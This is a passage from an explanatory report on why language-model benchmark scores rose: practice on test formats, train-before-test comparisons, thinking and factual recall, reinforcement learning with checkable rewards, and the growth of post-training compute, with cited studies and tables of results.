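If practice explains the gap, training older models on practice questions should create a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the practice questions and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads were slightly larger than those of the newer models, as expected, because every copy had practised and some of the newer models probably hadn't. When the researchers trained both the copies and the originals on the same questions, the difference fell to about 0.6 points on both tests.

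They also changed the format of the questions. In a lettered test like MMLU, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" test, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Testers normally use the cloze format for ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in points, regardless of which group was ahead. None of the gaps below 1.5 points is statistically significant.

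| Benchmark | Cloze format | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Every column uses the same questions, which test the same facts. If newer models had known more, or had memorised leaked answers, they should have led in the cloze format too, but they led only when they had to choose a letter. Leaks can't be ruled out completely, because the GSM8K leak in the Olmo data shows that memorising a question may not help a model answer it in an unfamiliar format. But leaks alone seem unlikely to produce the same pattern on three unrelated benchmarks.

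In Li's analysis, newer models of a given size gained about 7 points a year on MMLU but only 0.4 on SimpleQA, which isn't multiple choice. Better reasoning and practice with multiple-choice questions would each produce a difference like this, so both probably contributed.

Equal practice closed the gap less completely on harder tests. On GPQA the gap fell from 1.4 points to 0.2, but on MMLU-Pro it fell only from 3.6 to 2.4. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and the practice questions mostly had four, so the models had hardly practised choosing options past D. When the researchers randomly deleted six wrong options from each question, equal practice cut the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Familiarity with one format apparently doesn't carry over fully, even to a similar format.

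### What the causal claim assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better mainly because they had trained more on the test task. Newer models could also score higher because their developers used more compute, or because of other improvements such as better design. Outsiders can't observe how much a model has trained on the task, since few developers publish their training data. Fine-tuning all the models on the task prepares them equally for it, so any advantage that newer models keep at equal compute must have another cause. By this method, training on the task accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' advantage on MMLU at equal compute, and everything else accounts for −0.4 points.

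One of the two main assumptions behind this reasoning is that practice after pretraining has the same effect as practice mixed into pretraining. To check this, the researchers trained a simple program to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and MMLU score. It was right 64.6% of the time. When they fine-tuned the older models first, it was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

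The other assumption is that practice eventually stops helping, so a model with a head start loses its advantage once all the models have had enough practice. Otherwise, the newer models would have stayed ahead after all the models had trained on the same questions. The gap disappeared, which is some evidence for the assumption, but the assumption is also supposed to help explain that result.

The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for mathematics. The estimated direct effect on MMLU is −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so a large direct effect is unlikely. On GSM8K the estimate is 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so newer models could easily have been several points better or worse for other reasons. Fine-tuning on 600,000 worked maths problems may also teach a small model some actual mathematics, in which case the older models gained more than familiarity with the task.

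The researchers compared the best scores at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and the improvement was about six times smaller once all the models had been fine-tuned equally on the task. A forecaster in 2024 who measured how much more new models got out of each unit of compute would therefore have been measuring mostly the effect of training on the task. The analysis covers only progress at equal compute, which is part of what sets record scores. Developers also kept increasing compute, and scores rose with it.

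### Mathematics models after equal practice

Train-before-test needs suitable practice material, and the choice can change scores a lot. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They also point out that the practice set for MMLU is largely reading comprehension. This makes it less useful as preparation, but it also means the older models in the earlier study are unlikely to have learned MMLU's facts from it.

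Wang and Heckel's alternative needs almost no practice data. It adapts each model to a benchmark by reinforcement learning in two steps:

1. The model attempts a single problem over and over, and a program rewards it for correct answers. This teaches it what a finished answer should look like.
2. The model attempts the benchmark's own questions 32 times each, without access to the answers. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it.

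They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, and to variants that other teams had made from it by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the published results, the variants beat the base model by 27 points on average. After every model had gone through the two steps, the difference nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants.

In one extreme case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, against 50.0% for a variant trained with reinforcement learning. After the two steps, the base model scored 40.5% and the variant 46.3%, narrowing the gap from 49 points to 6. The base model was probably failing at first to give its answers in a form the marking program accepted, since it could solve 40% of the problems after so little help.

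The method is a form of reinforcement learning, like the training behind several of the variants, so it may quickly teach the base model the same mathematics as well as remove a difference in familiarity. This teaching is unlikely to be the main explanation, because one solved problem contains very little mathematics, and a majority vote can only reinforce answers that the model already gives more often than any other. Wang and Heckel also adapted models on one half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not just memorised their own answers.

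DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept a consistent lead after the two steps. They had been trained by distillation, meaning they learned from the outputs of a stronger model, here worked solutions by DeepSeek's R1. Such solutions can contain methods that the smaller model would not have found by itself. The true lead may be larger than measured, because Wang and Heckel cut answers off at 3,072 tokens and distilled models tend to write long solutions.

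The evidence is limited to small models and mostly to maths. The largest model in the maths comparison had 7 billion parameters, and the 27-point figure combines scores that different teams obtained with their own prompts and settings. In the one test outside maths, models had to name the illness in hospital cases. Google's 4-billion-parameter MedGemma rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen models scored about as well as human doctors. These results don't show how much familiarity affects the very large models that set records.

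### Predicting when larger models will begin to succeed

Fine-tuning on the task can also help predict how larger models will score. On many benchmarks, small models all score at chance, and scores begin to rise only above a certain model size, a pattern known as emergence. A forecaster who has only chance-level scores therefore has no trend to extrapolate.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it begin earlier still. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, *L*, which is lower the better the model predicts text. With the symbols renamed, their equation for the score is

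score = *s* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *b*

where *b* is the score of a model that hasn't started to improve, *s* is the slope after that, and *E*(*D*) is the loss at which improvement begins when the model has had *D* fine-tuning examples. They found that this starting point follows

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*p* + *q*

where *k*, *p* and *q* are numbers to be estimated. The researchers fine-tuned snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and fitted both equations to the scores. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The result is a prediction of how good a model has to be before it starts to succeed without any fine-tuning.

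The researchers checked the predictions against models from the same family with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, the method worked even when success began at 4.3 times the compute of the strongest model used for the fit. That multiple was 3.9 on GSM8K and only about 2 on two other language tests. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions. Because the two sets are separate, this was training on the task rather than contamination.

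Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same shift in a different set of models. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute without fine-tuning, and at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions. Scores also tracked compute much more closely after fine-tuning, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

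The method estimates when scores will start to rise, but not how high they will go. Its fourfold lead in compute is also short. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's forecast of some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute, which was possible because scores on those tasks had already begun to rise. They also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved almost none. It predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, but Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size, so nobody can check the prediction.

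### Scores by training stage in an open model

Most companies publish scores only for finished models, so outsiders can't tell which stage of training produced them. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published scores after every stage. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 71.7% on MMLU after pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens.

The next stage, called midtraining, used a mix of high-quality web text, maths, code, question-and-answer material and instruction data. The team ran it twice, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the two models. The merged model scored 76.9%, a gain of 5.2 points from less than 4% more text. After a final stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, it scored 76.2%. All of these stages came before post-training, and the team still calls the result the base model.

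Smaller trials suggest which training data mattered. In one, the team added instruction data and worked reasoning without increasing the total amount of text. Scores rose by 1.3 points on multiple-choice science questions, 1.7 points on other multiple-choice questions and 5.6 points on mathematics. In another, they added flashcards made from Reddit posts. MMLU rose from 55.6% to 58.8%, but scores on a group of tests without lettered options fell from 53.4% to 52.5%. The flashcards seem to have improved the model's skill at answering multiple-choice questions more than its knowledge.

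The team then post-trained the model. They first fine-tuned it on good responses, then used preference tuning to teach it to favour the better of two responses, and finished with reinforcement learning. They made one version, Think, that thinks before it answers and another, Instruct, that answers directly. The table includes PopQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. All scores are percentages for the 32-billion-parameter models.

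| Version and stage | MMLU | PopQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after fine-tuning | 85.3 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| Think, after preference tuning | 85.2 | 37.0 | 70.7 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 85.4 | 31.9 | 72.5 |
| Think, after three more weeks of it | 86.4 | 30.9 | 78.1 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 79.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 81.9 | 28.5 | 23.3 |
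| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 80.9 | 25.0 | 57.9 |

These scores aren't comparable with those of the base model, because the team tested the finished models by a different procedure that let them reason in writing. After the first round of fine-tuning, the later steps added about 12 points to Think's mathematics score and nearly 50 to Instruct's, but only one or two points to their MMLU scores. On PopQA, Think's score fell slightly and Instruct's rose slightly.

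PopQA scores rose by four or five points with preference tuning and fell again with reinforcement learning. Repeated runs of the test differ by only about 0.2 points, so these changes are not noise. The training probably changed how readily the model recalls stored facts, or how often it attempts an answer. It is unlikely to have added and removed the facts themselves, since pairs of chat responses contain few of the facts that PopQA tests.

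The previous generation's instruction-tuned model, OLMo 2, also with 32 billion parameters, scored 77.1% on MMLU and 37.2% on PopQA. Compared with it, the final Think model scored 9.3 points higher on MMLU and 6.3 lower on PopQA, and the final Instruct model scored 3.8 higher and 12.2 lower. Ettinger and colleagues also noticed slight losses on general knowledge in the base model, which they attributed to their emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Using MMLU to measure stored facts would therefore have suggested that the new models knew more, even though their PopQA scores fell.

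### Why gains from practice run out

Practice can raise *u* to at most 1. A model that knows 60% of the answers and uses that knowledge 90% of the time scores 65.5% on four-option questions. Perfect technique would add 4.5 points, while raising its knowledge to 80% with the same technique would add 13.5.

Leading developers now include practice in standard training, as the Olmo team did, so their models start close to that ceiling. Google gained six points on MMLU in 2022 by adding instruction tuning to a model that had none, but a team that fine-tuned a current model on more multiple-choice questions would have much less to gain. Familiarity with an established format therefore raises the record score once, and then becomes part of every competitor's score.

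Fine-tuning on the task can raise scores again for a while when a benchmark has an unusual format. It did so on the hospital cases, even for models that already had plenty of general training, and it may have had a milder effect on MMLU-Pro, with its ten options. Most questions on Humanity's Last Exam require a short exact answer. Current reasoning models train on such answers constantly, because they are the easiest kind for a program to check, so more familiarity with the format would probably add little.

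Fine-tuning can raise scores past the ceiling when it adds knowledge or skill, not just technique. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the most important current example. Another is training on large amounts of specialist text, which works like extra pretraining and needs the same repetition before the model learns rare facts.

In Wang and Heckel's experiment, the gains from distillation remained after models had equal practice, at least in mathematics. It is less clear whether distillation also transfers facts. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 77.8% on MMLU and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 85.4%, a gap that Ettinger and colleagues attribute mainly to distillation from Qwen's largest model. But the two were almost level on PopQA, at 23.7% and 24.3%. If distillation explains the MMLU gap, it seems to have transferred reasoning and technique without adding many facts.

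Even when distillation works, it rarely sets a record, because a student model usually scores below its teacher and so doesn't raise the maximum if the teacher's score is already public. The exception is when the developer has kept the teacher private. The public record can then jump when the distilled model comes out, although the advance came earlier, in the training of the teacher.

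## What thinking before the answer adds

Thinking before answering lets a language model do more computation on a question with the same weights. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so if it has to answer at once, it gets a single pass through its network to choose the first token of the answer. If it writes other text first, it gets another pass for each token of that text, and it can use the intermediate results it has written.

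### From step-by-step prompts to majority votes

A model that has to calculate 17 × 24 immediately may well get it wrong. It does better if it first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, because each step is easy and the last one only adds two numbers it has already written.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) credits the chain-of-thought method to three groups who published in 2022. Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues put worked solutions into few-shot prompts, and Kojima and colleagues got similar behaviour just by telling the model to think step by step.

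A model usually picks each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question can follow different steps and reach a different answer. In majority voting, the tester draws several attempts, ignores the steps and keeps the most common final answer. Whether this helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread, as two invented questions show.

| | 17 × 24 | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
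| Right answer | 408, in 40% of attempts | Canberra, in 30% of attempts |
| Wrong answers | Six different slips, 10% each | Sydney 60%, Melbourne 10% |
| Score with one attempt | 40% | 30% |
| Score with a vote of three | 47% | 25% |
| Score with a vote of very many | Close to 100% | Close to 0% |

For the product, at least two of the three attempts are right 35.2% of the time, and the vote succeeds. Another 36% of the time, one attempt is right and the other two give different wrong answers. A random tie-break picks the right answer in a third of those cases, which adds 12 points. The model is wrong more often than it is right, but its errors are spread across different answers, so the right answer gets the most votes over many attempts.

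On the question about Australia, the most common answer is a popular misconception, so adding votes makes it more certain to win. Voting should help more with calculation than with recall, because slips in a calculation tend to produce different wrong answers, while false beliefs about facts tend to produce the same ones. Multiple-choice tests make wrong answers more likely to agree, because there are only a few options and question writers choose the wrong ones to be tempting.

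### Where prompted thinking helped on MMLU

Sprague and colleagues tested in two ways whether a chain of thought helps with almost any question that requires reasoning, as many researchers assumed by 2024. They first went through 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chains of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

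The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Chains of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school maths problems, but did little or nothing for common sense and reading comprehension. They split the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Those with one accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. On the rest, models did almost as well when they answered directly.

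An equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, and the sorting depends partly on what the model wrote. But the survey of other people's papers supported the same conclusion without relying on this marker. One of the few apparent exceptions on MMLU is a set of questions about moral scenarios. Each question requires judging two separate stories, so the model has to combine two results, much as it would in a logic puzzle.

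Sprague and colleagues also tested what the written steps contribute. They had models turn maths and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a short computer program, and then either answer straight away or work through the plan step by step. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for little of the gain, and most of it came from working through the steps. This suggests that chains of thought mainly help models carry out a calculation without losing track. Running the program on a computer usually worked better still.

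From 2020 to 2023, then, prompting models to think before answering could improve MMLU scores only on questions that involve calculation. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have treated it as a minor source of gains on knowledge questions. But the models in these experiments predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and most of the non-mathematical tests were multiple-choice.

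### The same model with thinking on and off

Some newer models have a switch that turns thinking on or off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used it in *Thinking to Recall* to measure what thinking adds to factual recall when the weights stay the same. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, without search, on two sets of 1,000 questions. One set was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA. The other was EntityQuestions, whose templated questions each ask for a single fact, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain product.

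They drew 100 answers to every question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model has a chance *p* of being right on each attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A correct answer that comes up once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@100 of 63%. Testers don't know *p*, the chance that a single attempt is right, so they estimate pass@*k* from a larger batch of attempts. If three out of ten attempts are right, two attempts picked at random from the ten are both wrong with probability 7/10 × 6/9 = 47%, so pass@2 is about 53%. Pass@*k* indicates how many questions the model can get right at least once in *k* attempts, but a high score doesn't mean the model is useful, since somebody still has to pick out the right answer. Pass@*k* is also meaningless on multiple-choice tests like MMLU, because a pure guesser with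 four options and 16 attempts would get the right answer at least once 99% of the time.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets. The gap between scores with and without thinking often grew with more attempts, and thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of *k*. If thinking had only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, the gap should have closed with more attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets a model produce some facts that it could hardly ever produce otherwise.

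This is surprising because 903 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one step, so there is nothing to work out. There was no sign that thinking helped more on the questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. There were too few of those for a precise comparison, but breaking problems into parts clearly isn't the main reason for the gain.

### Filler text and recalled facts

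Thinking may help because the extra tokens, whatever their content, give the network more passes in which to find the fact. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from that. Its score with one attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

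To check whether thinking mode alone improved performance, regardless of text length, the researchers also tried a version with "Let me think." written only once. It did consistently worse than the long filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but scores declined from about 4,000 tokens onward. Older studies found that filler had no effect on models that weren't trained to think, so models probably learn to use the extra passes during that training.

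On nearly the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.9% and 56.9% with one attempt when it used its real chains of thought. Filler therefore seems to have produced most of the gain that a benchmark with one attempt per question would measure. But no amount of filler matched real thinking across the whole range of *k*.

The content of the chain of thought accounts for the rest. When the model thinks about a factual question, it tends to list candidates and related facts, which seem to make the right answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking, but got it right when it first listed the kings in order.

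To isolate this effect, the researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. These lists of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than meaningless filler of the same length. In the Nepal example, the model correctly named the tenth king when given the list of the others, but named the seventh when given filler. Some of the remaining facts mentioned the answer in another context, which may have given the model a hint. Removing every mention of the answer made the lists less helpful, but they still worked better than filler.

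The model can also invent facts while it thinks. Gekhman and colleagues had another copy of Gemini check each fact stated in the model's thinking by searching the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all of those facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. But among chains for the same question, those with false facts still ended in wrong answers more often, though by a smaller margin. Nobody deliberately inserted the false facts, so the comparison doesn't prove they caused the errors. Both could result from a chain that went wrong early on.

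In a simulation, the researchers kept only the reasoning chains in which the model stated facts and got them all right. This raised the score on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, and on EntityQuestions from 56.9% to 59.8%. The selection relied on a checker with web access, so these aren't closed-book scores, but they give a rough idea of what training a model to avoid false steps might achieve.

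### Which models gain most

Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect of thinking in one number. For each *k* from 1 to 100, they divide the gain in pass@k by the score without thinking, and then average the results with weights proportional to *k*:

Ω = Σ *k* · (on − off)/off ÷ Σ *k*

By this measure, thinking helped Qwen3-32B most and the stronger Gemini models less. The researchers infer that better models recall more of their knowledge directly. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that direct recall improves with model size.

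However, Ω measures relative gains, while benchmark records are measured in percentage points. A model that improves from 20% to 28% has a relative gain of 40%, and one that improves from 50% to 58% has a relative gain of 16%, but both gain eight points. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

Very weak models may gain little from thinking by any measure. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested several models with and without thinking on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, and competition mathematics. The percentages below are closed-book scores.

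| Model | TriviaQA, off → on | Natural Questions, off → on | Mathematics, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

The two larger models gained about 14 or 15 points on trivia. The smallest gained less than one, probably because it had few facts to recall. Thinking may therefore help most when a model has stored many facts but can't easily recall them. The small changes in mathematics for R1-Distill are less informative, because Ma and Hewitt turned thinking off by leaving the thinking part of the response empty, and a model can still write out its steps in the answer.

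These results seem to conflict with those of Sprague and colleagues, who found almost no gain outside calculation. One likely reason is that newer models have learned to use the time before an answer. Another is the question format, since multiple-choice options let a model recognize some answers it couldn't recall unaided, which leaves fewer recall failures for thinking to fix. Thinking should then help more on Humanity's Last Exam, which has many mathematics questions and mostly written answers, than on MMLU.

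### Training models to think unprompted

From around September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, developers increasingly trained models to think without being told to. DeepSeek's R1 and many others followed. The training uses reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Unlike pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains, it uses the model's own attempts instead of a fixed dataset. A common version works like this:

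1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program gives an attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The size of the push is the attempt's "advantage",

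*A* = (*r* − mean)/*σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Nobody specifies what the chain of thought should contain. If long chains with self-checking lead to more right answers, the model comes to write them by default.

Developers mostly train models on mathematics and code, where a program can easily check answers, so the models may not have learned the best way to think about facts. Ma and Hewitt found weak evidence for this. Telling even reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall by 0.8 points on average, but generally didn't help in mathematics. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA's training questions, rewarding right answers and giving it no access to documents.

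The model's score on TriviaQA's test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Another model extracted the answer from each response, and the answer counted as correct if it contained one of the reference answers. Under a stricter rule that requires an exact match, the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points instead of 10. Most of the extra gain comes from task familiarity, since the model had learned to state its answers in the expected form.

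On SimpleQA, which asks about rarer facts, the score rose only 0.6 points, from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the gain was not statistically significant. The training rewarded the model for producing facts but gave it no new ones to read, so it could do little to help with facts that weren't already in the weights. The trained model's chains of thought were only slightly longer and didn't look noticeably better, and often it just named the right answer sooner.

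Reinforcement learning can also raise scores on broader knowledge benchmarks. According to the trade site Aigazine, Liquid AI trained its LFM2-2.6B model further with reinforcement learning alone, and the model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.6% to 53.9%. MMLU-Pro involves a lot of calculation, so the gain may come more from reasoning than from recall.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

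Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing ability easier to reach. If so, the base model limits how much this training can add. If reinforcement learning instead teaches models to solve new kinds of problems, developers could keep improving an existing base model for a long time.

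One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. With one attempt at each problem, the trained models scored higher, in one case by nearly 30 points. But as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

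For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 40% of its attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 21% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model almost always solves the second problem at least once and the trained model never does.

Yue and colleagues observed this trade-off during training. In one run, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the score with 256 attempts fell. They also found that the base models already assigned a high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

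A base model might reach the right answer by luck after hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it got right. At least one solution was valid for 24 of 25 problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's success, although the sample is small.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe two replies. Some researchers argue that grading only final answers hides improvements in reasoning, and that reinforcement learning works better when the steps are graded too. Others report that longer, carefully controlled training does let models solve problems they could not solve before.

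Cai and colleagues point to a flaw in the usual training method, which is that the model learns nothing from problems beyond its ability. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is zero and so is every advantage, so the reward doesn't change the weights.

The proposed remedy begins by giving the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes worked solutions to 20 of these near the edge of the first model's ability, and the first model is fine-tuned on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, and the whole cycle runs three times. In tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of competition-style maths problems, ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the starting models, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points.

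The first figure supports Yue and colleagues. The second shows that the limit can move, but the new ideas came from a teacher, so that figure isn't evidence that reinforcement learning produces them by itself. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation extends what a model can solve.

The dispute is partly about scale. Both teams trained small models for short periods by the standards of leading developers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method that sustained "long, log-linear performance improvement" in a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. Log-linear means that each doubling of the training effort adds about the same number of points. This steady improvement is consistent with either view, since a model's score can rise a lot just because the model becomes more reliable at what it can already do. In the experiments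 by Yue and colleagues, the trained models with one attempt still scored more than 40 points below the base model with 256 attempts.

Leading developers also no longer use reinforcement learning alone. According to Interconnects AI, Microsoft trained several specialist versions of its model by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a single model on their solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning again. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teacher models. Even if reinforcement learning alone only sharpens abilities a model already has, a combination like this can pass methods from one model to another.

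Thinking raised pass@k on factual recall even with many attempts, but this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gekhman and colleagues compared the same trained model with thinking on and off, while Yue and colleagues compared two sets of weights and let both write chains of thought. Thinking can therefore widen what a model is able to recall, while the training that makes thinking habitual mostly improves the odds of success on each attempt. If a record is based on one answer per question, better odds improve it as much as new ability would, until the model reaches the limit of what its base allows.

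### Why post-training compute grew so fast

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why developers moved so quickly to this kind of training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, so developers could triple post-training compute and add only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, which would have nearly tripled the total.

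Epoch AI suggests, as a rough illustration, that $2 million of the new post-training let a model with $20 million of pretraining match one with $200 million. The estimate depends on the benchmark, and it can't fully apply to factual recall, because GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, beat o1 by about 15 points on SimpleQA.

The same reasoning led Epoch AI to conclude in September 2025 that compute for reasoning training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and that later models would again need more compute overall. It cites an estimate that this compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months if pretraining stayed the same. From then on, tripling reasoning training would double the total compute, and soon it would nearly triple it. Tenfold growth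 every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI also gave practical reasons why OpenAI had not applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The methods require many experiments, which take more time and compute on bigger models, and good training data, which takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, which became GPT-5.

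At least one developer has since reached the crossover. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used 20 times more reinforcement learning than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. Cursor gives no absolute figures, so it may have reached the crossover with much less compute than a leading laboratory would need.

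### New releases on an old base

Composer 1.5 is also a clear example of a new model built on an unchanged base. Cursor found that the model's score on an internal programming benchmark kept rising during training, improving most on difficult tasks. But Composer is a specialist coding model, and Cursor published no results on knowledge benchmarks.

OpenAI may have done the same on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Li's analysis of shared mistakes suggests that the company retrained at least some of the later GPT-5 versions.

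Grok 4.6, released on 12 August 2026 by xAI (now trading as SpaceXAI), is a more ambiguous case. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists it as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, made from that model's saved weights "through additional post-training and fine-tuning". The company's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both give a pretraining cutoff of January 2026.

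But Grok 4.6 differed from Grok 4.5 in more than its post-training. It also had a longer stage of what SpaceXAI calls supplemental training, which comes between pretraining and post-training. This stage included technical material written by other models, engineering texts and data from as late as June 2026. In *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), SpaceXAI credits it with producing "a stronger foundation" for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed.

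The stage resembles Olmo 3's midtraining, which added five points on MMLU before any post-training. SpaceXAI's documents therefore confirm that Grok 4.6 reused the original pretraining, but not that everything before post-training stayed the same. Attributing the whole gain to reinforcement learning would overstate its contribution.

Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, up from 56 for Grok 4.5 just over a month earlier. The new model did best at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task, rather than at answering self-contained questions. SpaceXAI reports a rise from 15.7% to 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work. None of these figures is a score on a knowledge benchmark, so they don't show how much the same training would raise a record on Humanity's Last Exam.

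Developers have since gone back to larger base models, as Epoch AI expected. Cursor says that it and SpaceXAI built the next version, Grok 4.7, on a new, larger base model and ran reinforcement learning for longer. While developing Composer 2, Cursor had already found that models that predicted text better after pretraining also performed better after reinforcement learning.

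## What search and other tools add

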